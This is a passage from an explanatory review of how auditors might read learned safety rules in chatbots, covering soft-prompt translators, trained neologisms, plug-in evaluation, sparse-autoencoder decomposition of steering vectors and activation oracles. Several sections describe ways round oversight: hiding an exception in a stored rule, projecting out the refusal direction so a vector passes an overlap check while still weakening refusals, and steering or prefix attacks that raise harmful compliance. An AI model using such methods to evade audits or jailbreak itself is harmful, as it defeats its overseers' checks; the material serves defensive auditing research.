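In their most useful experiment for an overseer, Ramati and colleagues looked for something that the developers of a soft prompt would not have intended. They used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Some words in SNLI occur more often with one answer, so a model can learn to guess from the word without comparing the sentences. The team trained ten soft prompts of 14 vectors and saved them over eight passes through the data. They then used a target prompt to ask the model which features it used to classify each label.

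From the start of training, words with known false correlations became more frequent in the model's descriptions, while two comparison groups of words became slightly less frequent. The researchers also measured whether the model was biased towards the answer linked to each word. For example, if 65% of the examples containing "outside" had the linked answer and the model predicted it for 70%, the bias was 5 percentage points. The bias was generally positive when the word had appeared in the description and centred on zero otherwise. A sign test gave a probability of about 3 in 100 billion that chance would produce a difference this large. That figure probably overstates the certainty, because all the measurements came from ten training runs and successive copies of the same soft prompt resemble each other.

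The experiment suggests that a description can expose a shortcut that the developer's official account of the task leaves out. But the researchers already had a published list of suspicious words to count. If a rule made an exception for one manufacturer's painkiller, an auditor would have to notice the name in partly garbled text without knowing which name to look for.

### Training a translator

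Kongsomjit and colleagues found that InSPEcT's output depended heavily on which layers they copied from and into. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 possible combinations, and most of them produced nonsense. Testing them all took about 25 minutes per task on a data-centre processor. The search also compared each output with the correct description, which an auditor would not have.

They instead trained a model on many soft prompts whose purpose they knew. They first had a language model invent 5,500 classification tasks, each with five related labels such as star, comet, galaxy, planet and nebula, and write 100 sentences for each label. They trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for every task. Then they trained a small LoRA adapter on a copy of the base model so that the copy would write out the five labels when given the 20 vectors. They kept a tenth of the tasks for testing.

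A second translator was trained on 539 language tasks from a public collection that includes written instructions, with ten paraphrases of each instruction, and tested on another 96 tasks from the collection. The table compares both translators with InSPEcT. Recall is the share of correct labels that appear in the text, the same as the class rate. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share, in order but with gaps allowed.

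| Test | Measure | Translator | InSPEcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented label sets | Recall | 0.80 | 0 |
| General tasks | ROUGE-L against the true instruction | 0.238 | 0.143 |
| General tasks | Performance retained when the text serves as the prompt | 32% | 13% |

InSPEcT's score of zero is partly due to the set-up. The researchers used only 50 of the invented tasks to choose a pair of layers, then used that pair for all of them. InSPEcT found every label for three of the five standard datasets that Ramati and colleagues had used.

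One test task shows how a recall as high as 0.80 could still mislead a pharmacy's auditor. The labels were analgesic, antifungal, antibiotic, antiviral and antipyretic. The translator produced the first four but replaced "antipyretic" (a drug that reduces fever, such as ibuprofen) with "antiseptic". If these labels had been the forbidden subjects in a safety rule, the auditor would have received a believable list with one ban missing and another invented.

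The translator could also describe soft prompts that worked badly. One soft prompt reached only 41% accuracy at sorting sentences into pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow, yet the translator's description included all five labels. This conflicts with the link between accuracy and readability that Ramati and colleagues reported. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that such a soft prompt may contain the right instructions, but the small base model fails to carry them out. If so, a clear description of a ban is no evidence that the model follows it.

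On the general tasks, the translator often got the answer format right but the subject wrong. For a task about whether one sentence could be the result of another, it gave the correct labels, "plausible" and "not plausible", but described the task as being about plot holes. The errors could be much worse on data unlike the training tasks. The second translator described the five-class film-review prompt as sorting sentences into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO", in text as fluent as the correct descriptions.

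The score of 32% comes from feeding the translator's texts back to the base model as ordinary prompts. For each soft prompt, the researchers generated ten texts, kept the one that did best on the task's training examples, and tested it on new examples. The chosen texts scored 0.22 on average, while the soft prompts scored 0.7. This is weak evidence that the translator is poor, because the true instructions, written by people, scored only about 0.24 on the training tasks. Even a perfect translation would probably have retained only about a third of the soft prompts' performance. A soft prompt evidently supplies more than a statement of the task, perhaps including the exact form answers should take.

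A deeper problem for auditing is that the translator was trained to produce the official instructions, which say what each task is. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore cannot report how a soft prompt solves the task. Suppose a developer has trained the dosage ban with a hidden exception. A translator trained on soft prompts for bans, each paired with the sentence its developer wrote, would tend to produce a similar sentence that omits the exception. To report the exception, it would need training examples whose target text described such exceptions too.

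### Asking for the meaning of a trained word

A more direct method is to train a single vector and use it as a word. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) adds one new entry to a model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding. The new word, or neologism, appears at the end of a request in the fixed sentence "Give me a {neologism} answer." It works much like a soft prompt of length one, but because it sits inside ordinary text, the auditor can also ask the model what it means.

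One of the seven trained behaviours was refusal, so this is a rare test of something close to a safety rule. A strong language model wrote the training replies, with instructions to refuse each question and invent an excuse. The data covered 700 general questions with three replies each. The new word's embedding started as a copy of the embedding for "single". Training then made the refusals more probable than Gemma 3 4B's normal answers when the new word was present.

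To get a definition of the new word, Hewitt and colleagues gave the model a 12-item questionnaire. The items asked for synonyms, a description of the answers the word called for, the tone of the reply, or an instruction that would produce the same behaviour. To keep the model on the question, they supplied the first words of every reply, such as "Okay, {neologism} responses are characterized by". They also ran a nearly identical questionnaire without the new word. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the replies into one long instruction.

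The researchers did not assume that such a definition was true. They proposed plug-in evaluation, which replaces the learned numbers with the decoded text and measures whether the behaviour stays the same. Here they removed the trained word, put the long instruction or a synonym in its place, and asked 100 new questions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how strongly each reply showed the wanted behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10. The results for refusal were:

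| What produced the replies | Mean score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with nothing added | 1.3 | 0% |
| Training replies (the target) | 9.1 | 100% |
| The learned word | 8.7 | 95% |
| The long description | 7.2 | 76% |
| First synonym, "ineffective" | 3.1 | 23% |
| Best synonym, "nonfunctional" | 4.7 | 44% |

The share of the gap closed is the rise above the base model's score divided by the rise needed to reach the target. For the long description, it is (7.2 − 1.3) / (9.1 − 1.3), or 76%. Averaged over all seven behaviours, the learned words closed 92% of the gap, the long descriptions 83% and the first synonyms 25%.

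Part of the description may have come from the model's behaviour rather than from what it reported about the word. The summariser saw the model's replies as well as its definitions, and replies to prompts containing the new word often showed the trained behaviour. For example, one word taught Gemma to say "like" as often as possible, and its questionnaire answers were full of "like". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked up this pattern from the answers and included it in the instruction.

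A trained word can also change a model's behaviour without the model being able to answer questions about it reliably. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) ran a pilot on two Qwen models, showing them sample answers and asking whether the word's trait was present, or which of two answers had more of it. Words trained only with requests like "Give me a {neologism} answer" failed in 11 of 12 configurations. Words trained on questions about them, such as whether a sample answer contained the trait, passed in 17 of 18 runs and narrowly missed in the other. The test did not ask for free definitions, but it suggests that ordinary training can teach a model to act on a vector without teaching it to recognise what the vector stands for. An auditor who receives a finished file can't add the question training afterwards, and a developer who can add it could also train the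 model to give false answers.

### Synonyms that mislead people

Hewitt and colleagues got the idea for plug-in evaluation from an odd result. They had trained a word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, and they asked the model for ten synonyms. Gemma made up an explanation that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its synonyms included "no", "lack" and "absence". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to prompts, Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe was little more than a list: mascarpone, coffee, ladyfingers, repeat. "Lack" also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

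Hewitt and colleagues call such terms machine-only synonyms. These terms reliably produce the behaviour in a model, but a person would not guess the behaviour from them. "Lack" does suggest shortness once someone has explained it, but without the explanation an auditor could reasonably take it to mean that the answers omit something important. The first synonym for the refusal word, "ineffective", could also mislead. An auditor who found it in a pharmacy's rule might conclude that the chatbot warns customers about medicines that don't work.

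A word can also work on another model without being readable to people. Kongsomjit and colleagues fed their translated texts to GPT-4o mini and took the good results as a sign of natural language, because gibberish made for one model usually fails on a different one. But "lack" carried over from Gemma to Gemini and still misleads people. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google and may share training methods, so this was an easier test than the one on GPT-4o mini.

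Familiar words can also mislead. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that a model's categories probably differ from human ones even where they overlap. For example, researchers named one unit in a network the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked the tone of reviews, but the name encourages people to assume that the unit matches their own idea of sentiment. The paper recommends using a new label as a reminder that the differences still need investigating. Similarly, if a decoded rule contains the phrase "medical advice", the auditor should test whether it covers questions about opening hours, vitamin tablets or two spoonfuls of syrup before assuming that the phrase has its usual meaning.

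### What plug-in evaluation can prove

A text can get a high plug-in score without correctly describing the learned numbers, because the score only measures whether the text causes roughly the same behaviour. In the refusal experiment, the long description that closed 76% of the gap never mentions refusing or making excuses. It tells the model to adopt a "rigid, detached, and highly procedural persona", to be vague or incomplete, and to include odd symbols. An overseer who read it would expect a broken chatbot rather than one that refuses. The description scores well because a model following it fails to answer, and the judge rates the result as close to a refusal.

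Another of the seven words made Gemma give wrong answers, and its description scored even higher than the training data, at 127%. The training replies contained factual errors, whereas the description specifies random words, strings of characters and misspellings. Those are wrong answers too, but the description wouldn't help someone find out whether a chatbot gave believable false answers.

An average score also doesn't show which questions a rule covers. For example, the pharmacy's auditor might test the model on 100 questions, 40 of which ask about doses. With the stored rule, the model refuses exactly those 40. The decoded text reads "Do not discuss medicines for children", and with that text the model also refuses 40 questions, but only 15 of them are about doses. Both versions have a refusal rate of 40%, so their averages match. But with the text, the model wrongly refuses 25 questions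 and answers 25 that it refuses with the stored rule, so the two versions disagree on half the test.

If each version refuses a share m of the questions, and both versions refuse the same questions in a share o, they disagree on a share 2(m − o). With m = 0.40, o can be anything from 0 to 0.40, so they can disagree on up to 80% of the questions. With m = 0.95, o must be at least 0.90, so they can disagree on at most 10%. Equal refusal rates therefore guarantee close agreement only when the versions refuse nearly all or nearly none of the questions.

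The refusal word of Hewitt and colleagues belongs to the first kind. Every question in its training data was paired with a refusal, so the description could not misplace the boundary between questions to refuse and questions to answer. A real safety rule has to distinguish a question about how much ibuprofen to take from one about where the ibuprofen is. The 76% therefore doesn't measure how well the method would recover a selective ban.

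The auditor can fix part of this by comparing the two versions question by question, counting separately the questions the model refuses only with the stored rule and those it refuses only with the text. Both counts still depend on which questions the auditor chooses, and a hidden exception will not appear in either unless a question triggers it.

A low score is also ambiguous, because a correct description can score poorly if the base model does not follow it well. In the translator study, the true instructions scored about a third as well as the soft prompts. One of Zheng and colleagues' trained safety prompts likewise worked far better than the same words as plain text. An auditor who finds such a gap knows that the text does not fully replace the soft prompt, but cannot tell whether the description is false or just less effective.

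The auditor also needs to know how much of a good score came from the soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* includes the necessary control, though its task is finding objects in photographs. With the soft prompt in place, the model describes the objects in each training image and then condenses the descriptions into one instruction, which the researchers test on the base model. The instruction scored 12.5 on a detection scale that runs to 100, against 10.8 when the model received only the names of the objects. The same procedure without the soft prompt produced an instruction that scored 12.2, so the soft prompt accounted for only 0.3 of the 1.7-point gain.

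For the pharmacy, the equivalent control is to give the same questionnaire to the base model with no soft prompt. A general-purpose chatbot may already describe itself as cautious about medical advice. If the two sets of answers produce similar descriptions that lead to similar refusals, the auditor has learned about the base model but still doesn't know what the stored rule adds.

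## Breaking a steering vector into readable parts

A soft prompt is part of the model's input, so an auditor can let the model process it and then ask the model to describe it. A steering vector is added later, to activations the model has already computed from the customer's words. If the pharmacy has stored its ban on dosage advice as a steering vector, the auditor can compare the vector's direction with directions whose effects researchers have measured, or try to rewrite it as a sum of simpler directions with readable labels. Both approaches assume that the direction reveals what the rule does.

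### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, challenge that assumption. They argue that many different vectors produce the same behaviour, so no test of behaviour can pick out one of them as the true direction for a trait. For small changes, the effect of steering is roughly

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

Here o₀ holds the model's scores for every possible next token without steering, and o holds the scores with it. J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each score changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then J(v + n) = Jv, so a developer could add any multiple of n to the steering vector v without changing the output. The set of all vectors n for which Jn = 0 is the null space of J.

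Suppose activations had only three numbers. The first determines whether the chatbot refuses, the second determines which brand of painkiller it recommends, and the later layers don't use the third. The steering vectors (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 5) then have the same effect on every answer, even though their cosine similarity is only 0.37. The vector (2, 3, 0) causes the same refusals as the other two, but the 3 adds a second rule that changes which brand the chatbot recommends. An auditor who only counts refusals would miss that rule.

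In a real model, J changes from prompt to prompt, so n is harmless only if it has no effect on the later layers' output for any prompt. J also has tens of thousands of rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and only a few thousand columns, so its shape doesn't guarantee that any direction has exactly zero effect. The argument therefore depends on measurements.

Venkatesh and Kurapath made those measurements on style traits, not safety rules. They tested formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For each trait, they computed a steering vector from 50 pairs of prompts, then added a random vector at right angles to it. Classifiers scored the trait in the answers to 100 new prompts. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible.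 The average d over ten random vectors was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

A random direction seldom has much to do with formality, so the formality score would barely move whether the later layers ignored the random vector or used it for something else. The researchers' measurements of the token scores can distinguish these two cases. The table shows how far the steering vector moved those scores, and how much further they moved when a random vector of the same length, at right angles to the steering vector, was also added.

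| Model and trait | Shift from the steering vector | Further shift from the added vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.73 | 40.93 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.06 | 118.24 |
| Llama, formality | 119.12 | 64.36 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.88 | 98.70 |

On Qwen, the added vector moved the output about as far as the steering vector did. If it had no effect on the later layers, the last column would be close to zero.

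Venkatesh and Kurapath stress a different comparison, in which the added vector moved the output 27% to 53% less than replacing the steering vector with a random one did. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular one does. Simple geometry therefore predicts that adding will have about 0.71 times the effect of replacing, even without a null space, and Qwen's five ratios run from 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's are lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, because random vectors had less effect there than the steering vector, though their effect was still large. The trait test also made smaller changes than the output test, since its random vectors always had a length of 1, whatever the length of the steering vector.

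The estimate of the null space's size is also doubtful, because it is based on how activations varied over 200 prompts. At Llama's middle layer, only 59 of 4,096 directions showed variation above the chosen threshold. But 200 prompts can't reveal more than 200 directions, and pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may still have a strong effect.

The experiments therefore support a narrower claim, that different vectors can have the same effect on a measured trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also supports this claim. It compared seven types of training prompt on datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The vectors for the same behaviour pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well overall. In the pharmacy example, a vector unlike any known refusal direction may therefore still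 enforce the ban, and a perfect score on refusals does not rule out a vector like (2, 3, 0).

Two steering vectors can also be almost identical but behave differently. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in which a tiny change to a steering vector has a large and erratic effect. They tested sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal on three models with seven to eight billion parameters. The 15 sharpest directions typically accounted for only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. Steering along that part alone made the model favour the opposite of the intended first word on 53% to 100% of inputs, and on 100% for refusal on Llama at all three layers tested.

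Subtracting the sharp part left a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.974 to the original, but the cleaned vector steered better in all 25 comparisons of full written answers. So the auditor can't conclude that the pharmacy's deployed vector enforces the same rule as the approved one just because their similarity is 0.98.

### Five directions and one behaviour

Yap (2026, *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*) found a similar mismatch between direction and behaviour in a larger model, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, acting as an agent. Yap made vectors for five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. Yap tested them in 50 scenarios where the model could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user a question. All five vectors made the model less likely to ask the user, although no two had a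 cosine similarity above 0.086. Yap concludes that the model has one dominant disposition, to act or to ask, which several unrelated directions can shift.

Of the five vectors, only the tool-use and risk vectors act at the same layer, and comparing directions across layers means little. The similarity between these two is −0.065. Both made the model ask the user fewer questions. At its highest setting, the tool-use vector replaced the questions mainly with web searches, which made up 88% of all tool calls. The risk vector mostly suppressed the questions without replacing them with other actions. The autonomy measure doesn't capture this difference because it counts every run without a question to the user as autonomous, even if the model used no tools.

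A count of refusals could miss the same kind of difference in the pharmacy's chatbot. One vector might make the chatbot decline and refer the customer to the pharmacist, while another makes it decline without a referral.

### Why a sparse autoencoder misreads the vector

The auditor would learn more from a full list of what a vector contains than from a score on one trait. A sparse autoencoder seems to offer such a list. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, which it picks from a list of thousands:

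f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc), then â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step turns the activation a into an amount f for each feature. The function σ sets negative amounts to zero. The second step multiplies each feature's direction by that feature's amount and adds the results to rebuild the activation as â. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. Ideally, the pharmacy's vector would break down into something like three parts "medicine doses", two parts "refusal" and one part "ask a professional".

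Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed why this usually fails. They used Gemma 2 2B and a public autoencoder with 16,384 features. They mainly studied a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, and repeated the tests on six others, including one for refusal. They also decomposed a vector of all zeros. Adding that vector to an activation changes nothing, so its correct decomposition is empty. The table lists the five most active features for three of the vectors, with their activation values.

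| Zero vector | Corrigibility vector | Refusal vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 (89.06) | 4888 (95.04) | 4888 (101.77) |
| 15603 (35.94) | 15603 (36.34) | 15603 (41.35) |
| 7589 (19.80) | 12695 (22.64) | 7655 (16.05) |
| 15471 (11.84) | 7589 (18.89) | 7589 (14.12) |
| 2350 (10.74) | 2350 (11.35) | 10520 (13.15) |

Most of these amounts come from b_enc, a fixed offset that the autoencoder adds to every input. The amount for feature 4888 in the corrigibility vector is 95.04, but 89.06 of that appears even when the vector is zero. An auditor who looked up the label of feature 4888 would therefore learn almost nothing about the rule.

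Steering vectors are much shorter than ordinary activations, so the autoencoder's offset dominates. Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations share a constant part, whatever the text, and the offset has learned to cancel it. Making a steering vector by subtracting one average activation from another removes that part, and lengthening the vector can't restore it. Other tools trained on ordinary activations, including natural language autoencoders (models trained to describe activations in words), may have similar trouble with a steering vector on its own.

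The other fault is that the autoencoder can't give a feature a negative amount. A vector made by subtraction should contain negative amounts of some features and positive amounts of others. Mayne and colleagues found that 47 of the 100 features that differed most between the positive and negative refusal prompts were stronger on the negative ones. The autoencoder gives such features an amount of zero, which makes them look irrelevant.

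Sometimes a negative amount of one feature appears in the decomposition as a positive amount of another. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts, so the vector should have contained a negative amount of it. The decomposition instead showed none of 14004 and a positive amount of feature 3517, which points nearly the opposite way (cosine similarity −0.82) but was rarely active on either set of prompts. In the pharmacy's case, "less talk of numbers and units" could appear as more of some unrelated subject.

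### Decomposing the examples before subtracting

Mayne and colleagues proposed decomposing each activation before subtracting. Suppose the feature "apology" averages 5 when the model refuses a dosage question and 1 when it answers, while "numbers and units" averages 0 and 6. The differences are +4 and −6, so the list correctly shows more apology and fewer numbers. The autoencoder receives only ordinary activations, and the subtraction allows negative amounts. But each difference includes the errors of two decompositions, and the auditor needs the developer's example prompts as well as the vector. The team left testing to later work.

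Mayne and colleagues also discuss two methods that keep the list of features but use optimisation to find the amount of each. One replaces the encoder, and the other refines the encoder's amounts. They say this solves the offset problem. Both methods still need a way to choose between less of one feature and more of its opposite.

There may be no single right choice. Mayne and colleagues point out that the same vector could strengthen a feature in one activation and cancel an opposing feature in another. The pharmacy's vector might strengthen the "refuse" feature on a dosage question but weaken the "give details" feature on a question about opening hours, so a description that fits the first case could be wrong for the second.

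Yap avoided the problem by building vectors from features. The method runs contrasting prompts through the model, lists the features in each activation, and fits a formula that predicts the trait from the features. The steering vector is the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's weight in the formula, which can be negative. The developer therefore knows which features went into it. Out of 16,384 features, 48 account for half of the autonomy vector's squared length, and 315 for 95% of it.

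Yap had not yet examined which texts activate those features, so the parts had numbers but no labels. Even with labels, an auditor couldn't assume that a vector does what its labels suggest. The formulas for risk-taking and tool use explained 79.5% and 79.2% of the variation in their traits, but only the tool-use vector led the model to take new actions.

### Disentangling Steering Vectors

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, train a small autoencoder on the differences themselves. The averaging behind an ordinary steering vector blends together everything that distinguishes the positive examples from the negative ones. Their pipeline goes back to the individual differences:

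1. Run two sets of prompts and responses through the model and save the activation of every response token. Pair each activation from the positive set with the most similar one from the negative set, then subtract. The pairing is meant to cancel what the two tokens have in common and leave the difference in context.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has only 16 features, about four of them active at a time, and its decoder has no fixed offset. Every rebuilt difference is therefore a sum of the 16 directions and nothing else.
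3. Steer the model with each direction separately on ten general instructions. A language model compares the answers with the unsteered ones and writes a short label for the change.
4. Steer again on 128 new instructions, and have a language model score how well each answer fits the label, from 0 to 2. Keep directions that are relevant to the positive set and score above 1 on average, then have several judges vote to remove duplicates.

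The team tested this on two layers each of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One experiment contrasted medical research questions with general instructions. The other contrasted unsafe responses with safe ones, which is closer to a safety rule. At layer 15 of Llama, the vector for unsafe content split into six labelled parts, including breaking into computer systems, disinformation, avoiding detection and grooming victims. Another part, surprisingly, was labelled "Claims the request is illegal or prohibited."

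The vector was meant to make the model less safe, but part of it seemed to push towards refusal. If so, removing that part should make the model more willing to help with harmful requests. The researchers subtracted it and measured the effect with StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores from 0 to 1 how far a model assists with such requests.

| Model and layer | No vector | Unsafe vector | Unsafe vector without the refusal part |
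|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The prediction held at the earlier layer of each model, and a second training run with a different random start gave similar results there. This is better evidence than a plausible label alone, because the label was used to predict behaviour and the prediction could have failed. However, the gain was large in only one of the four cases and absent at Llama's later layer.

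The labels also describe what the model did when the researchers added a direction, which may not be what the direction encodes. A direction for "this is a dangerous subject" could lead a safety-trained model to call a request illegal, even if it didn't encode refusal.

Hiramatsu and colleagues also checked whether each part had a more uniform effect than the whole vector. A language model labelled the main change in each of 128 steered answers, and the team measured how similar the labels were in meaning. For the unsafe vector at Llama's layer 15, the average similarity was 0.193 with the whole vector and 0.551 with the parts. At Qwen's layer 13, the whole vector scored higher (0.504, against 0.438 with the parts) because it was already mostly about cyberattacks.

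Some of the improvement came from the filter in the fourth step, which keeps only directions with a consistent effect. To find out how much, the researchers skipped the autoencoder and put 16 randomly chosen differences through the same labelling and filtering. Across all eight tests, 13 random directions passed the filter, compared with 36 from the autoencoder. Random directions passed in seven of the tests, and in five of those they were more uniform than the whole vector. The autoencoder mainly helped by supplying more usable directions.

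The auditor would also want to know whether the parts add up to the vector in the file. The researchers scaled the original vectors up to the length of the training differences, and the autoencoder then rebuilt them with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, which leaves about 8% of the squared length unexplained (1 − 0.96²). The sharp directions that Azizi and colleagues found held no more than about 5%, so that missing 8% could matter. The rebuilt vectors also used between 9 and 14 of the 16 features, including some that the filter had discarded and left without a usable label.

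The number of parts depends on how many features the autoencoder has. At Qwen's layer 13, an autoencoder with 16 features gave 7 usable parts for the unsafe vector, while 64 features gave 18 and 128 gave 33. The longer lists included subjects missing from the shortest one, such as methods of suicide and the spread of airborne pathogens. If the pharmacy's auditor gets seven parts and none concerns children's medicines, an autoencoder with more features might still reveal one that does.

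Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition is neither unique nor complete, and that language models did the judging with no human labels to check them against. The pipeline also needs the two sets of examples, so an auditor who has only the finished vector can't use it. A hidden exception would be hard to find even with the examples. If one training example in a hundred concerned the favoured manufacturer, it would contribute about 1% of the average, and an autoencoder with only 16 features would be unlikely to learn one for it.

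### Overlap with the refusal direction

Without the training examples, the auditor can still measure how far a vector points along the base model's refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) did this for vectors designed to affect traits other than refusal. There were nine such traits, including sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and opposition to LGBTQ rights. The team tested the vectors on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, with 100 harmful requests. Some requests came with a simple attack, such as an order to begin the answer with "Sure, here are step-by-step instructions".

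Without an attack, steering usually changed the success rate of harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. With an attack, some vectors raised it by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50. For example, Qwen 14B refused to explain how to counterfeit money even when told how to begin its answer, but gave instructions when the sycophancy vector was added.

The names of the traits did not reliably predict how the vectors would affect attack success. A sycophancy vector made a model more compliant, as might be expected, but a vector for cooperating with other AI systems made the models harder to attack. Overlap with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. When the attack dictated the opening words, the correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six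 models. Vectors that pointed along the refusal direction reduced successful attacks, and vectors that pointed against it increased them. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed this link only in the other two test conditions.

The overlap also changed how often the models refused harmless requests. On the Qwen models, the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights points along the refusal direction, and it sharply increased these refusals. The self-awareness vector points the other way and reduced them. A pharmacy that added a vector for a friendlier tone could weaken its dosage ban without changing the vector that encodes it, so the auditor needs to examine every vector in use.

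Li and colleagues then tested whether the overlap was the cause. They removed it from each vector before steering:

v⊥ = v − (v · r)r

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The new vector is at right angles to r, so its measured overlap with r is zero. Yet the average effect on attack success fell by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, and that later layers may rebuild the removed part.

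A large overlap is therefore a good warning sign, but a small one doesn't show that a vector is safe. A developer who wanted to weaken refusals without being noticed could use the same formula to make a vector that passes the overlap check and keeps most of its effect.

### Whether a prompt could produce the same state

There may be no sentence that does exactly what a steering vector does. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions, no text prompt puts the model in the same internal state as the vector does.

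A model has a finite vocabulary, so one could in principle list and number all its possible prompts. Each prompt produces particular activations, which are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering moves an activation away from its point, and the proof shows that it almost never lands on another. The proof treats activations as smooth functions of the model's weights. For any two prompts, the weights that make the steered activation of one equal the ordinary activation of the other form a set of zero volume. A model trained in the ordinary way from random weights therefore has zero probability of producing a match. The result covers vectors made by subtracting averages, which is the standard method. Someone could design a vector to force a match at one token, but the activations would differ again at the next.

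The team tested the refusal direction and a vector for an "evil" persona on three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Their search tries every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeps the one whose activation matches. It recovered the original prompts exactly from ordinary activations, but found no match for steered activations, even at the first token.

When the researchers accepted the nearest token instead, they usually got the original prompt back. The steered model complied with a request to write a hacking program, but the model refused when given the recovered prompt. Nearest-word projection fails in much the same way on soft prompts, returning familiar text with no trace of the trained change.

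The theorem rules out only exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come. They also showed that a prompt can produce similar behaviour through a different internal state. When they filled a prompt with 32 or 64 examples of the model answering harmful requests, the model began to comply, as it does under steering. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

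Making Llama 3 8B begin its reply with the word "Here" had nearly the same effect as steering. The model complied with 93% of harmful requests, compared with 4% normally and 99% under steering. A version with extra safety training complied with none of the requests after "Here" but with 91% under steering. These figures are rough because they come from searching replies for set phrases, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be an artefact.

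For the pharmacy, a sentence such as "Do not say how much medicine to take" might lead to nearly the same refusals as the vector. The sentence can't recreate the vector's activations, so the auditor would have to compare answers with the vector on and off to find out how similar the behaviour is.

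## Models trained to put activations into words

Comparing the pharmacy chatbot's answers with the steering vector on and off reveals only what the auditor thinks to ask about. A tool that described the activations in English while the vector was on could suggest better questions. Patchscopes does this using a copy of the model with no extra training, but its descriptions change with the choice of layer. Researchers have since trained models, called verbalizers, to describe activations in words. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a general description without being asked a question.

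### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under inspection with a LoRA adapter trained for this one task. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use it as follows:

1. Run the model under inspection on a prompt and save K activations, v₁ to v_K, from one layer.
2. Write a second prompt that contains the layer number, K placeholders and a question, such as whether the text is positive.
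3. After the oracle's second layer, change the activation hᵢ at each placeholder to hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ/‖vᵢ‖.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The formula keeps the direction of vᵢ but discards its length. If the auditor gave the oracle the pharmacy's steering vector by itself, the input would be the same whether the chatbot applied the vector at strength 2 or 20, even though the chatbot might refuse no requests at 2 and every request at 20.

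Training makes the oracle more likely to give the correct answers to about a million questions. Some questions are about conversations in which the assistant had a hidden instruction to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. Others come from seven yes/no classification tasks. The rest require the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the saved activations, and any text can supply those answers without human labelling. Training an oracle for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 8B took ten hours on one data-centre processor.

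All the training activations came from the unmodified model. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to keep secrets that their prompts did not state. In one test, based on the game Taboo, 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. Another test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that follows coded instructions in its prompt without revealing them. The oracle scored 59% on this test, against 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, though, a simple prompting trick beat the oracle. None of the tasks tested a rule about what to refuse.

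A verbalizer could do well on many tests just by guessing the text around an activation. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then fed the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. Asked for details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. The oracles therefore recovered a small share of the facts stored in the weights. The team also warns that the oracles often guess wrong and give an answer even when their confidence is low, because they weren't trained to express doubt.

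### Natural language autoencoders

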